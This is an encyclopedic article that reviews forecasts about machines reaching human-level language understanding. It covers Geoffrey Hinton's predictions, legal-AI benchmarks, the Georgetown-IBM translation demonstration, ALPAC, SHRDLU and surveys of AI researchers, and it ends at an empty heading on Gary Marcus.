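# Human-Level Language Understanding in Machines: The Forecasts, the Arguments and the Record

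## What would it mean for a machine to understand language at human level?

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to get computers to make sense of ordinary human language. Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted that machines would soon do this as well as people do. In 2014 and 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, predicted that such networks would soon hold natural conversations and have common sense. Critics answered that such systems could not understand language at all. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought the argument to a large public. Deciding who was right requires some agreement on what counts as understanding and which people the machine has to match.

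### Neural networks and next-word prediction

A neural network is a large mathematical function built out of many small, similar steps. Each step, which researchers call an artificial neuron because it loosely resembles a nerve cell, multiplies each of its input numbers by another number, called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes the result to the next layer of neurons. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples.

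A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example "the cat sat on the", where the next word is "mat". Early in training, a network might give "mat" no higher a probability than "moon" or "of". Because the training text has "mat" there, training adjusts the weights to make "mat" slightly more likely after those words. After enough text, "mat" and "floor" both get sizeable probabilities and "of" gets almost none. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Grammar alone is not enough for some predictions, such as Schüle's example of a question about the capital of France, where the next word is "Paris".

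To write, the model picks a word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of single predictions:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat)

The upright bar means "given". In practice the units are tokens, which can be fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show that a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The chatbots people use have also had post-training, which is further training with example instructions, human ratings or checked answers. A finding about a model trained only on next-word prediction may therefore not hold for these chatbots.

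### Fluency, correct answers and inner understanding

Someone who says that a machine understands language may mean that it produces fluent text, that it answers correctly about what a text says and implies, or that it has an inner state that qualifies as understanding. Forecasts tend not to distinguish these claims, although evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Fluency is the easiest to check, because competent readers can judge it just by reading. It is also a weak guide to anything else, and very polished writing may even suggest that the author isn't human. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert reviewers cited a lack of mistakes as a feature of the summaries they suspected AI had written. They attributed errors such as missing words and bad grammar to human writers.

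Testing understanding by checking for correct answers requires questions that a reader can answer only by drawing inferences from the text. The main risk is that the model was trained on the same questions or similar ones, so a careful tester changes a detail to make the remembered answer wrong. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Ullman did this in 2023 with a standard puzzle about beliefs. A person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, passed the original puzzle. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model failed to account for the change. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its failure is no evidence about current models, but the method is still sound. Failures also need interpretation. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors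 went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, so the problem was partly knowledge about bags rather than reasoning about beliefs.

Inner understanding is much harder to pin down. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who defines understanding as good performance on the test has to favour LOOK-UP, but those who care about what is inside the system will favour EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

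EQUATION can answer a question about a time missing from the table, but LOOK-UP cannot. This is why researchers rely so heavily on unfamiliar test items. But success on new items is conclusive only on what Chen and colleagues call an ability-based account of understanding. On a model-based account, where understanding means having the right internal representations, the same success is indirect evidence. Some philosophers add further conditions that no test score measures directly, such as conscious experience or a suitable causal link between the system's words and the things they refer to.

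Researchers can also look inside a language model, since anyone who holds the weights can read every number in it. Keller and Eisenmann report two such results. In the first, Bürger and colleagues used the activity in one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to separate true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In the second, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found an internal step for Texas that led to Austin. That looks more like EQUATION than like LOOK-UP. Such tracing works only for some prompts, however, and inspection can also produce evidence for the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, yet the street map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets.

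Mixed findings like these are roughly what Freeborn's account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) would predict. It holds that a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to its target and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but in a "fractured" way, with little to unify the pieces. If that is right, a plain yes or no is the wrong kind of answer to whether a system understands language. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the system and what it is supposed to understand. Evidence can settle whether a particular model understands English word order far more readily than whether language models understand language.

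### Formal and functional competence

Much of the confusion between fluency and other abilities comes from how people judge each other. Someone who talks well can usually think as well, so listeners treat fluency as a sign of thought. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) try to counter this inference in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* by separating two kinds of skill.

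Formal competence is command of the rules and patterns of a language. English speakers who have it can tell that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. They use "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" is next to the verb, and they accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on skills that aren't specific to language: reasoning, knowing facts and everyday objects, keeping track of events in a story, and working out what other people want. "Water!" can come from a thirsty person in a desert or an impatient diner, and a listener needs more than the rules of English to tell which request is meant.

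The evidence for the split comes mostly from studies of the brain. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, lose nearly all their language, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Roughly the reverse happens in semantic dementia, where people can still speak but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin. The loss shows even when they are tested with pictures instead of words. Brain scans also support the split, because the regions that respond to sentences do not respond to sums or logic problems.

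If people can have one of the two skills without the other, so can a machine, and next-word prediction gives some reason to expect this. Every sentence in the training text gives evidence about grammar. The text covers much less common sense, because people seldom write down what everybody knows, and a likely continuation need not be true. Mahowald and colleagues quote a typical slip: "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Both sentences are grammatical, but the first leaves no dog for the second to refer to. For formal skill, they report results from BLiMP, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) made of paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model that had seen only about as much language as a child might hear scored 86%, against a human baseline (the score of a sample of people) of 89%.

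Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. The second conclusion is now dated, because it rested on models up to GPT-4, which still made mistakes in arithmetic with large numbers. Keller and Eisenmann record gold-medal performance by language models at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. This does not refute the distinction between formal and functional competence, since Mahowald and colleagues expected only that functional competence would take more than next-word prediction, either further training or added components.

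*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction needs more justification than it has received, and that separate brain circuits do not prove that language and thought develop separately in a person. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal and general knowledge of concepts as functional, but it is not obvious where one ends and the other begins. Three of the same researchers have since conceded this in part in *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025), which calls the boundary "somewhat elusive". That paper contrasts shallow understanding, which stays with patterns of word use, with deep understanding, in which the reader builds a mental model of the situation. It adds that there is no agreed way to measure depth from behaviour. People do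 not always understand deeply either, and "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine to many readers until they try to say what it means.

### Human level compared with whom?

Human level is usefully defined as performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated language task, not as flawless performance. Whether a machine meets that standard can depend on which people and which task are chosen. An ordinary speaker can follow a phone call and pass on the gist but cannot translate a patent, and a professional translator who can do that may be unable to write a novel worth reading. The language matters too. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that success in English carries over to languages with little written text, languages with a very different structure, or signed languages. The length of the text also matters, since following a character through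 a whole book is different from reading a paragraph. So does the time allowed, because a translator given ten minutes is easier to match than the same translator given a week.

Studies of legal work show how much the result can depend on the comparison group and the task. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models matched or beat junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at checking contracts. Law professors are a more demanding comparison group. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that 16 professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons and preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. However, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, the task was to answer 40 contract law questions from first-year students. This is a striking result for tutoring, but it doesn't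 show how well the same systems would draft a merger agreement.

A machine's summary of a contract or other legal document can beat lawyers' summaries and still leave out points that a good summary needs. In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four legal AI tools with lawyers. For the summaries, law firms supplied 20 documents and listed 197 points that good answers had to contain. The lawyers covered 50.3% of the points. All four tools did better, and the best, CoCounsel, covered 77.2%. In another part of the study, the lawyers were asked whether a contract could end for cause or breach. They correctly answered yes but lost marks for leaving out the cure period (the time a party gets to put a breach right), which every AI tool mentioned.

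On that reading, the machines are above human level if "human" means an average lawyer working without AI. Vals AI deliberately asked for "average" lawyers. The lawyers had two weeks, and some of the documents in the study ran to hundreds of pages. They also lost points for brevity that a busy client might not have minded. An AI model marked the answers, checking one required point at a time.

Now suppose the client wants to rely on a summary without opening the contract. CoCounsel's score of 77.2% means its summaries left out nearly a quarter of what the law firms regarded as the minimum. With about ten points per summary, and if misses were random, the chance of a complete summary would be 0.772 to the tenth power, or roughly 8%. For the lawyers it would be about one in a thousand. Real misses cluster, so the true shares of complete summaries were probably higher, but a system can score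 well on individual points and still produce few summaries that get every point right.

Tests with all-or-nothing marking produce low scores. In May 2026, *Legal Agent Benchmark Initial Results*, from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, reported a top score of 7.1% on a broad set of legal tasks. Some weeks later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its own version, and Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%. Both tests marked the models against a checklist and did not compare them with lawyers, so the scores show that the models fell short of complete work, but not that they did worse than people would.

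Gaps in a summary are also hard to see. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a reader can look up an invented citation, but a missing fact leaves no trace in the text, so finding it means redoing the work. Human review only partly solves this problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions at about the same rate.

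The lawyers in the Vals AI study outperformed the AI tools on a different contract task, redlining, which means amending a contract or explaining the changes in one. The lawyers scored 79.7%, and neither of the two competing tools, both from early 2025, scored above 65%. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that by October of that year, in a follow-up on legal research, AI products also equalled or exceeded lawyers in accuracy.

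## What did Geoffrey Hinton predict, and when?

In his forecasts about language, Hinton seldom specified which people a machine would have to match, or on which task, and he gave no date for many of them. He made the forecasts in interviews, talks and an online question session rather than in research papers, so some of the best-known wording was written by journalists. The uncertainty about wording matters most for the forecast that machines would have common sense within a decade.

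Hinton does not seem to have foreseen today's chatbots early in his career. Wright (2026), who interviewed him in 1983, recalls that the power of large language models was only vaguely implicit in Hinton's approach, and that nobody fully grasped this until much later.

### The forecasts of 2014 and 2015

At the start of 2014, Hinton said on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2014), a Washington radio programme, that language understanding was a very hard problem. He gave no date for when computers would do it really well, saying this was "very hard to predict". He recommended starting with something simpler, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. A system can do that without understanding the whole review, but it must still work out how a word like "although" changes the sentiment of a sentence.

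He also described a search that Google would love to have, which could find a YouTube video of someone walking into a lamp post because they were distracted. Nobody could label that much video by hand. He suggested that one way around this was to train a network to predict the next frame, since doing that well requires some understanding of what is going on.

Hinton was just as cautious in *Behind the Mic*, a short Google documentary, where he said that machines were still a very long way from understanding sentences. The film probably dates from 2014, because Gizmodo Australia placed its technology 62 years after a speech recogniser that Bell Laboratories built in 1952. If so, he made this cautious statement in the same year as his first optimistic forecasts.

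Hinton made the optimistic forecasts in November 2014, when he answered questions from Reddit users. He said that recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry a running record forward, had raised his hopes. He expected encoder-decoders to take over machine translation in the next few years. In an encoder-decoder, one network turns a sentence into numbers, and another turns the numbers into a new sentence.

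*Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (Manning, 2015) quotes two more of Hinton's forecasts from the session. Hinton said he would be disappointed if, in five years' time, nothing could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. He also predicted that "in a few years time" a chip in the ear would work "just like a real Babel fish", the creature in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that translates speech for its wearer. Manning noted that, at the time, deep learning had not yet cut errors in the harder language tasks as sharply as it had in speech and image recognition.

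According to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, Hinton also believed that deep learning would do real reasoning "in the not too distant future". He said he had not believed this until DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought that year, built a network with a memory it could write to and read from. The network had learned a procedure for sorting.

In the same session, Hinton warned against judging understanding by conversation. People had been fooled by ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that rearranged users' own words, because they projected meaning into its answers. He thought answering questions about pictures was a better test.

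The common-sense forecast comes from an interview that the *Guardian* published in May 2015. The newspaper reported that computers would have common sense within a decade and that people might talk with them for pleasure, though irony would take longer. Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015) repeated much of this the same month. It said Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation, and credited "thought vectors", Hinton's name for lists of numbers that represent the meaning of whole sentences.

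The *Guardian* put "common sense" in quotation marks but not "within a decade", so the ten-year figure is best treated as the newspaper's paraphrase. A Digital Trends article gave the timing as "in the next few years". That article isn't very careful (it attributes IBM's Watson to Intel), but it shows how easily the deadline changed in retelling. Hinton may well have said ten years, but we don't have his exact words, any conditions he attached, or a definition of common sense.

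### Longer timescales, 2016 to 2018

Over the next three years Hinton mostly gave longer timescales, at least for the harder abilities. In 2016 he told Robinson, in *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, that computers would eventually surpass the human brain, but at different times for different abilities. He said it might be "a very long time" before they understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. He at least specified a comparison group, though "people" could mean anyone from a casual reader to a literary critic.

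In January 2017 the technology site Gigaom asked Hinton, in *Four Questions For*, whether he would see true artificial intelligence in his lifetime. He replied that if this meant autonomous agents with human-level perception, language, reasoning and control of movement, the answer was "probably not". He would not rule it out, because it was very hard to see more than about five years ahead. He pointed out that ten years earlier most AI researchers would have seen no hope of translating with neural networks that learned all their linguistic knowledge from raw data, and that this was now the best way to translate.

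Hinton's "probably not" covers all four abilities together. It would still be correct if a machine talked as well as any person but could not tie a shoelace, so it is weak evidence of what he expected for language alone. In the same interview, he was much more confident about a narrower task, saying that computers would "soon" understand what was going on in videos.

He made a similar distinction later that year. In a March lecture, *Dr. Geoffrey Hinton Talk* (2017), he imagined asking Google for a document about climate change that claims to be scientific but is rubbish. A system would have to extract the thoughts from the sentences and check whether they make sense together, which he expected "not very soon but eventually". By contrast, the slides for Hinton's *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute* list really smart personal assistants that "will know how to hold a conversation"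 among the things coming soon. The University of Toronto Governing Council's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Governing Council of October 26, 2017* (2017) give the date of that presentation.

In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford asked Hinton about a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through a wide-ranging conversation that lasts two hours rather than five minutes. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that a machine would pass "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" from then, and a very small one that it would happen before the end of the next decade. He also thought there was a big probability that something else would wipe out humanity within the hundred years.

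In 2018 he told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before big neural networks were really as good as people at reasoning. This was not necessarily a retreat from his 2014 forecast for the "not too distant future", which was about real reasoning of some kind rather than reasoning that matched people's.

### From "how much" to "they do understand"

In October 2020, halfway through the decade in the *Guardian* forecast, Hinton still counted common sense among the important capabilities to tackle. The title of the interview, MIT Technology Review's *Deep learning is going to be able to do everything* (2020), comes from a claim he made in it, but in the same sentence he said that "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" would be necessary. One example of the kind of breakthrough he meant was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all later language models. He also wanted a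 massive increase in scale.

When asked about common sense, Hinton brought up GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that year. He said that it clearly had to understand a lot to write as it did, but that it was unclear how much. He saw a stronger case in a machine that opened a drawer, took out a block and then reported having done so, because it would be hard to say that such a machine did not understand what it was doing.

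By 2023, Hinton had tested ChatGPT with jokes, which it could explain, and brain teasers, which it could solve, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. He called this "way more reasoning than we thought these things could do a few years ago". It seemed to him that machines were passing the Turing test for the first time, although forming an impression from using a chatbot is much less demanding than the two-hour test he had discussed with Ford. University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reports that he said of large language models in an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*, "These things do understand."

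Hinton had already credited GPT-3 with some understanding, and he later became surer of this, but he changed his mind about timing. Goodyear reports in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* that he had once thought AI would not surpass human intelligence in our lifetimes, and was no longer sure. In a transcript from The Singju Post, he dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023, when it struck him that digital intelligence might be better than the brain's kind. Toronto Life reports his new estimate for AI smarter than humans as perhaps five to 20 years.

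Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* attributes Hinton's change of mind to a machine's grasp of a joke. Only a few years earlier, he had said that jokes might take a very long time. He still thought AI was terrible at telling them, "but we'll get there".

Hinton has held to the new view since. Pique Newsmagazine's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter* reports his 2025 argument that people wrongly take a system's mistakes as proof that it never understood. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Hinton, then 78, believed AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime.

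### The forecasts and their deadlines

| Date | Claim | Whose wording | Deadline | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Computers understand language really well | Hinton, on The Kojo Nnamdi Show | None | Undefined |
| November 2014 | A system watches a YouTube video and tells its story | Hinton, quoted by Manning | November 2019 | Fairly clear, but the type of video and the quality of the story are open |
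| November 2014 | Encoder-decoders take over translation | Hinton, on Reddit | "Next few years" | Clear: the main translation services adopt them |
| November 2014 | An ear chip translates like a Babel fish | Hinton, quoted by Manning | "A few years" | Clear as a device, open as to quality |
| November 2014 | Deep learning does real reasoning | Hinton, quoted by KDnuggets | "Not too distant future" | Vague |
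| May 2015 | Computers have common sense | *Guardian* paraphrase, repeated by Android Authority | May 2025 | Very vague |
| May 2015 | Machines converse naturally and even flirt | *Guardian* paraphrase, repeated by Android Authority | "On the brink" | Vague |
| 2016 | Computers understand poetry, jokes and satire as well as people | Hinton, to Robinson | None; perhaps "a very long time" | Comparison with people, but no test |
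| January 2017 | Agents reach human level in perception, language, reasoning and movement | Hinton, in *Four Questions For* | Probably not in his lifetime | Demanding: all four at once |
| March 2017 | A search engine detects documents whose arguments do not hold together | Hinton, in a lecture | "Not very soon but eventually" | Clear task, no required accuracy |
| October 2017 | Smart assistants hold a conversation | Hinton, on a slide | "Soon" | Vague |
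| 2018 | A machine passes a two-hour Turing test | Hinton, to Ford | 2028 to 2118; very unlikely before the end of 2029 | Clear, apart from the choice of judges and the pass mark |
| 2018 | Neural networks reason as well as people | Hinton, to Ford | "Quite a long time" | Comparison with people, but no test |
| 2020 | Deep learning does everything | Hinton, to MIT Technology Review | None; needs breakthroughs and scale | Almost impossible to refute |
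| 2023 | Language models understand | Hinton, quoted by the University of Toronto | Already true | No test given |
| About 2023 | AI becomes smarter than humans altogether | Paraphrase in Toronto Life | Roughly 2028 to 2043 | Vague |
| June 2026 | AI surpasses human intelligence | Paraphrase in Fortune | His remaining lifetime | Vague |

The years for the two-hour Turing test are counted from 2018, and "the next decade" is read as the 2020s. That forecast and the YouTube one are the easiest to check, since each has a date and describes something an outsider could observe. Hinton was too hopeful about video and, if his later impressions are right, may have been too cautious about conversation.

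Hinton's short-term predictions have also failed outside language. According to a profile published with the transcript of his 2017 lecture, he has conceded that he was wrong to predict in 2016 that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years.

### The YouTube forecast

Hinton's remark that he would be disappointed did not specify how likely success was, but he clearly thought five years was enough. He also asked for a story, which is more than a list of what appears on the screen. In the lamp-post video, a system that reports "a man is walking" and then "a man is holding his head" has recognised two events but missed the story, which is that he wasn't looking where he was going.

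Halfway to the deadline, the examples in Hinton's talks were still captions for single photographs. One slide from October 2017 has the caption "A close-up of a child holding a stuffed animal". He explained in the March lecture that one network turned the picture into numbers, and a second network, of the kind used in machine translation to write out sentences, turned those numbers into a caption.

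Video was harder because a system had to pick out the events and connect them. In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017), Krishna, Hata and colleagues released 20,000 videos with about 100,000 sentences, each tied to a stretch of time, so that researchers could train and test systems on this task. In *VideoBERT* (2019), Sun, Myers and colleagues at Google trained a model on a huge collection of YouTube cooking videos. The model helped a captioning system write a short line for each step of a recipe, but people had already marked where the steps began and ended.

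Park, Rohrbach and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inference for Multi-Sentence Video Description* (2019), described video description as still in its infancy. They listed fluency, coherence and relevance to the video among the main problems with longer descriptions, and a story needs all three. The forecast therefore failed on the ordinary meaning of telling a story about what happened. It came true only on a very generous reading, because by November 2019 a program could write a few sentences about a short YouTube clip.

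Video narration began to work about four years after the deadline. In November 2023 OpenAI published a worked example, *Processing and narrating a video with GPT's visual capabilities and the TTS API*, in which a version of GPT-4 received still frames from a wildlife clip of wolves and bison, then wrote a description and a voiceover script. In February 2024 Google's *Our next-generation model* introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in a whole 44-minute Buster Keaton film and describe its plot.

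The film is silent, so the model could not just summarise the dialogue. Google's demonstration also had the model find the moment when a piece of paper, a pawn ticket, comes out of someone's pocket and report what was written on it. A model could have learned the plot of a century-old film from written summaries, but these are unlikely to include the wording of the ticket, let alone the minute at which it appears.

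## Who else forecast success or failure?

Hinton missed his deadline for video stories, but others in his field have been wrong by much more. In 1954 the promoters of the first public demonstration of machine translation expected working systems within three to five years, but were wrong by decades. Sceptics have also made forecasts that can be checked. Since 2016, thousands of researchers have answered surveys about when machines would translate, write essays or produce a bestseller.

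### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page story in the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) reported a demonstration of machine translation by researchers from IBM and Georgetown University. Their computer had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of syntax. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and the machine printed English such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Plumb wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words it could store. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a machine specially for translation, which should be ready in three to five years.

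Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, was just as hopeful. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, quotes his forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might well be a fact in important areas of several languages. Dostert also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used six rules for 250 words, so he expected each rule to cover nearly five times as many words.

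The rules worked through number codes in the dictionary. The Russian for "major general" is "gyeneral mayor" (in the project's spelling), with the words in the opposite order from English. The entry for "mayor" carried the code 110, which made the program look back for a code 21. The entry for "gyeneral" had a 21, so the program printed the two words in reverse. Other codes determined which of two possible translations of a word the program used.

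This worked well on the day because the linguist Paul Garvin had prepared the sentences and the codes together. Hutchins notes that none of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had a subordinate clause. Their English translations mostly avoided "the" and "a", which Russian lacks and a translator normally has to add. No word had more than two English translations, and the rules dealt almost entirely with adjacent words. In one sentence, the program worked through a string of codes just to translate a word as "site" instead of "place".

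Enlarging the vocabulary would have taken much more than entering new words. 250 words form about 31,000 possible pairs, and 20,000 words form about 200 million. Most pairs never need a rule, but any new word can have several meanings and can change which meaning of its neighbours is right. The Georgetown researchers examined the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The demonstration did raise money, which Hutchins thinks was probably Dostert's more important aim. The CIA supplied about $400,000 over three years, and nearly $1.5 million after that.

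### ALPAC's verdict on machine translation

In 1964 the US government asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than human ones. One program had translated the Russian for guinea pigs, literally "little sea pigs", as "the maritime piglets". In a 1965 test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

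ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences and pointed out that they were more readable than output from ten years later. Garvin had chosen the 1954 sentences to suit the machine, whereas the newer programs were translating a real article about space biology, so the comparison doesn't show that the programs had got worse. ALPAC called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Its advice was based partly on economics. The government had spent about $20 million in ten years trying to mechanise a job that people were doing well enough, and about 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service. *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes a dramatic cut in funding after the report. Nelson (1967) found only a few US institutions still running projects, including Georgetown, the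 University of Texas and the CIA.

ALPAC's forecast was right about the next few years. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule one out, and it never claimed that machines could not translate. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day but thought it "anybody's guess" when the necessary knowledge would arrive. Yngve believed that a machine would first have to understand what it was translating. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field, had similarly argued that it would need knowledge of the world.

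### SHRDLU and its toy blocks

John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, warned in 1966 that "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past". Two years later Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, began work on SHRDLU, a miniature model that became widely admired.

Winograd's program, SHRDLU, held typed conversations about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It could carry out orders, ask which pyramid the user meant, explain why it had moved a block, and learn that a "steeple" was a particular kind of stack. It could also resolve an ambiguous sentence by checking where the objects were. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that the pyramid was already on the block and had to go into the box, or that the block was already in the box and the pyramid had to go on top of it.

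This was full dialogue by the standards of the time, but SHRDLU relied on a complete list of the objects in its world, their positions and the possible actions, and Winograd had written the definition of each word as a small program for that world. Moving to a bigger world was not a simple next step, because nobody can make such a list for an ordinary kitchen. Someone who asks for "something to put the soup in" may want a bowl, a flask or a freezer box, depending on who is eating and when. Every new topic would have needed its own hand-written facts, and those would have had to work with all the earlier ones. Nobody found a way to extend SHRDLU to everyday conversation, and Winograd later left this line of research.

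### What AI researchers expected

Surveys at least reduce the influence of any one enthusiast. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded in 2016. Each respondent gave three points on a curve, such as the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The team averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%.

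| Milestone | Wording in 2016, shortened | Respondents | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | About as good as a fluent person with no skill at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages | 42 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| School essay | A history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 42 | 2026 | About three years early |
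| Bestselling fiction | A novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 27 | 2049 | Undecided |

The translation milestone was fairly easy to meet, since it compared machines with bilingual amateurs. By 2024 the best systems met it for ordinary texts in widely used languages. The essay forecast was too cautious. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay at the end of 2022. A few months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark in the US history exam that American high-school students take for college credit, which includes essays. Plagiarism detectors did little to stop such essays, because they look for copied text and a language model usually writes new sentences.

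Bestselling fiction is harder to judge, because sales also depend on publicity and on whether readers will buy a book by a machine. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 266 forecasters answering *Will a book written by a language model make the NY Times* put the chance at 65% before 2030. Even if that doesn't happen, a model might already be able to write a good enough book.

Later surveys asked about feasibility in this sense. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023, about four times as many as took part in a similar survey in 2022. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents expected six tasks to take more than ten years, and translation, school essays and bestselling fiction were not among them. The expected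 date for a bestseller had therefore moved from 2049 to 2033 at the latest.

Much of this movement came after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date by which machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it fell to 2047. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, for an average shift of one year.

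The exact years also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, the answers averaged 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, the result was 34 years away. They also got 2047 when they asked about all tasks but 2116 when they asked about all occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which nine researchers in one group estimated when there would be an even chance of human-level translation. Their median was ten years, but individual answers ranged from one year to 200.

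### Could a model trained on text understand language?

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images or other sources.

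Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word's meaning. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed, compared with only 31% in Europe. Because US respondents were over-represented, the overall figure of 51% is not a reliable estimate for the whole field. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding even in principle, so good scores alone were unlikely to end the argument.

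The survey also included forecasts about methods. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in the field, although respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. Half thought that some important problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar or word senses. The leading language models of 2026 do without them, so that forecast has little support so far, but it had no deadline.

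The closest thing to a repeat is a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 303 researchers from several fields which abilities current systems lacked. Only about a third selected understanding as one of the missing abilities, which Højer and colleagues see as a change since 2022.

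There probably was some change, but the two results are hard to compare. Michael and colleagues asked what some model could do in principle, while Højer and colleagues asked what existing models lacked. Leaving an item unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent thought models had it, since 47% did not tick embodiment, meaning a physical presence in the world, even though ChatGPT plainly has no body. About 71% of respondents still denied that current systems were intelligent.

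### Gary Marcus's challenges and bets

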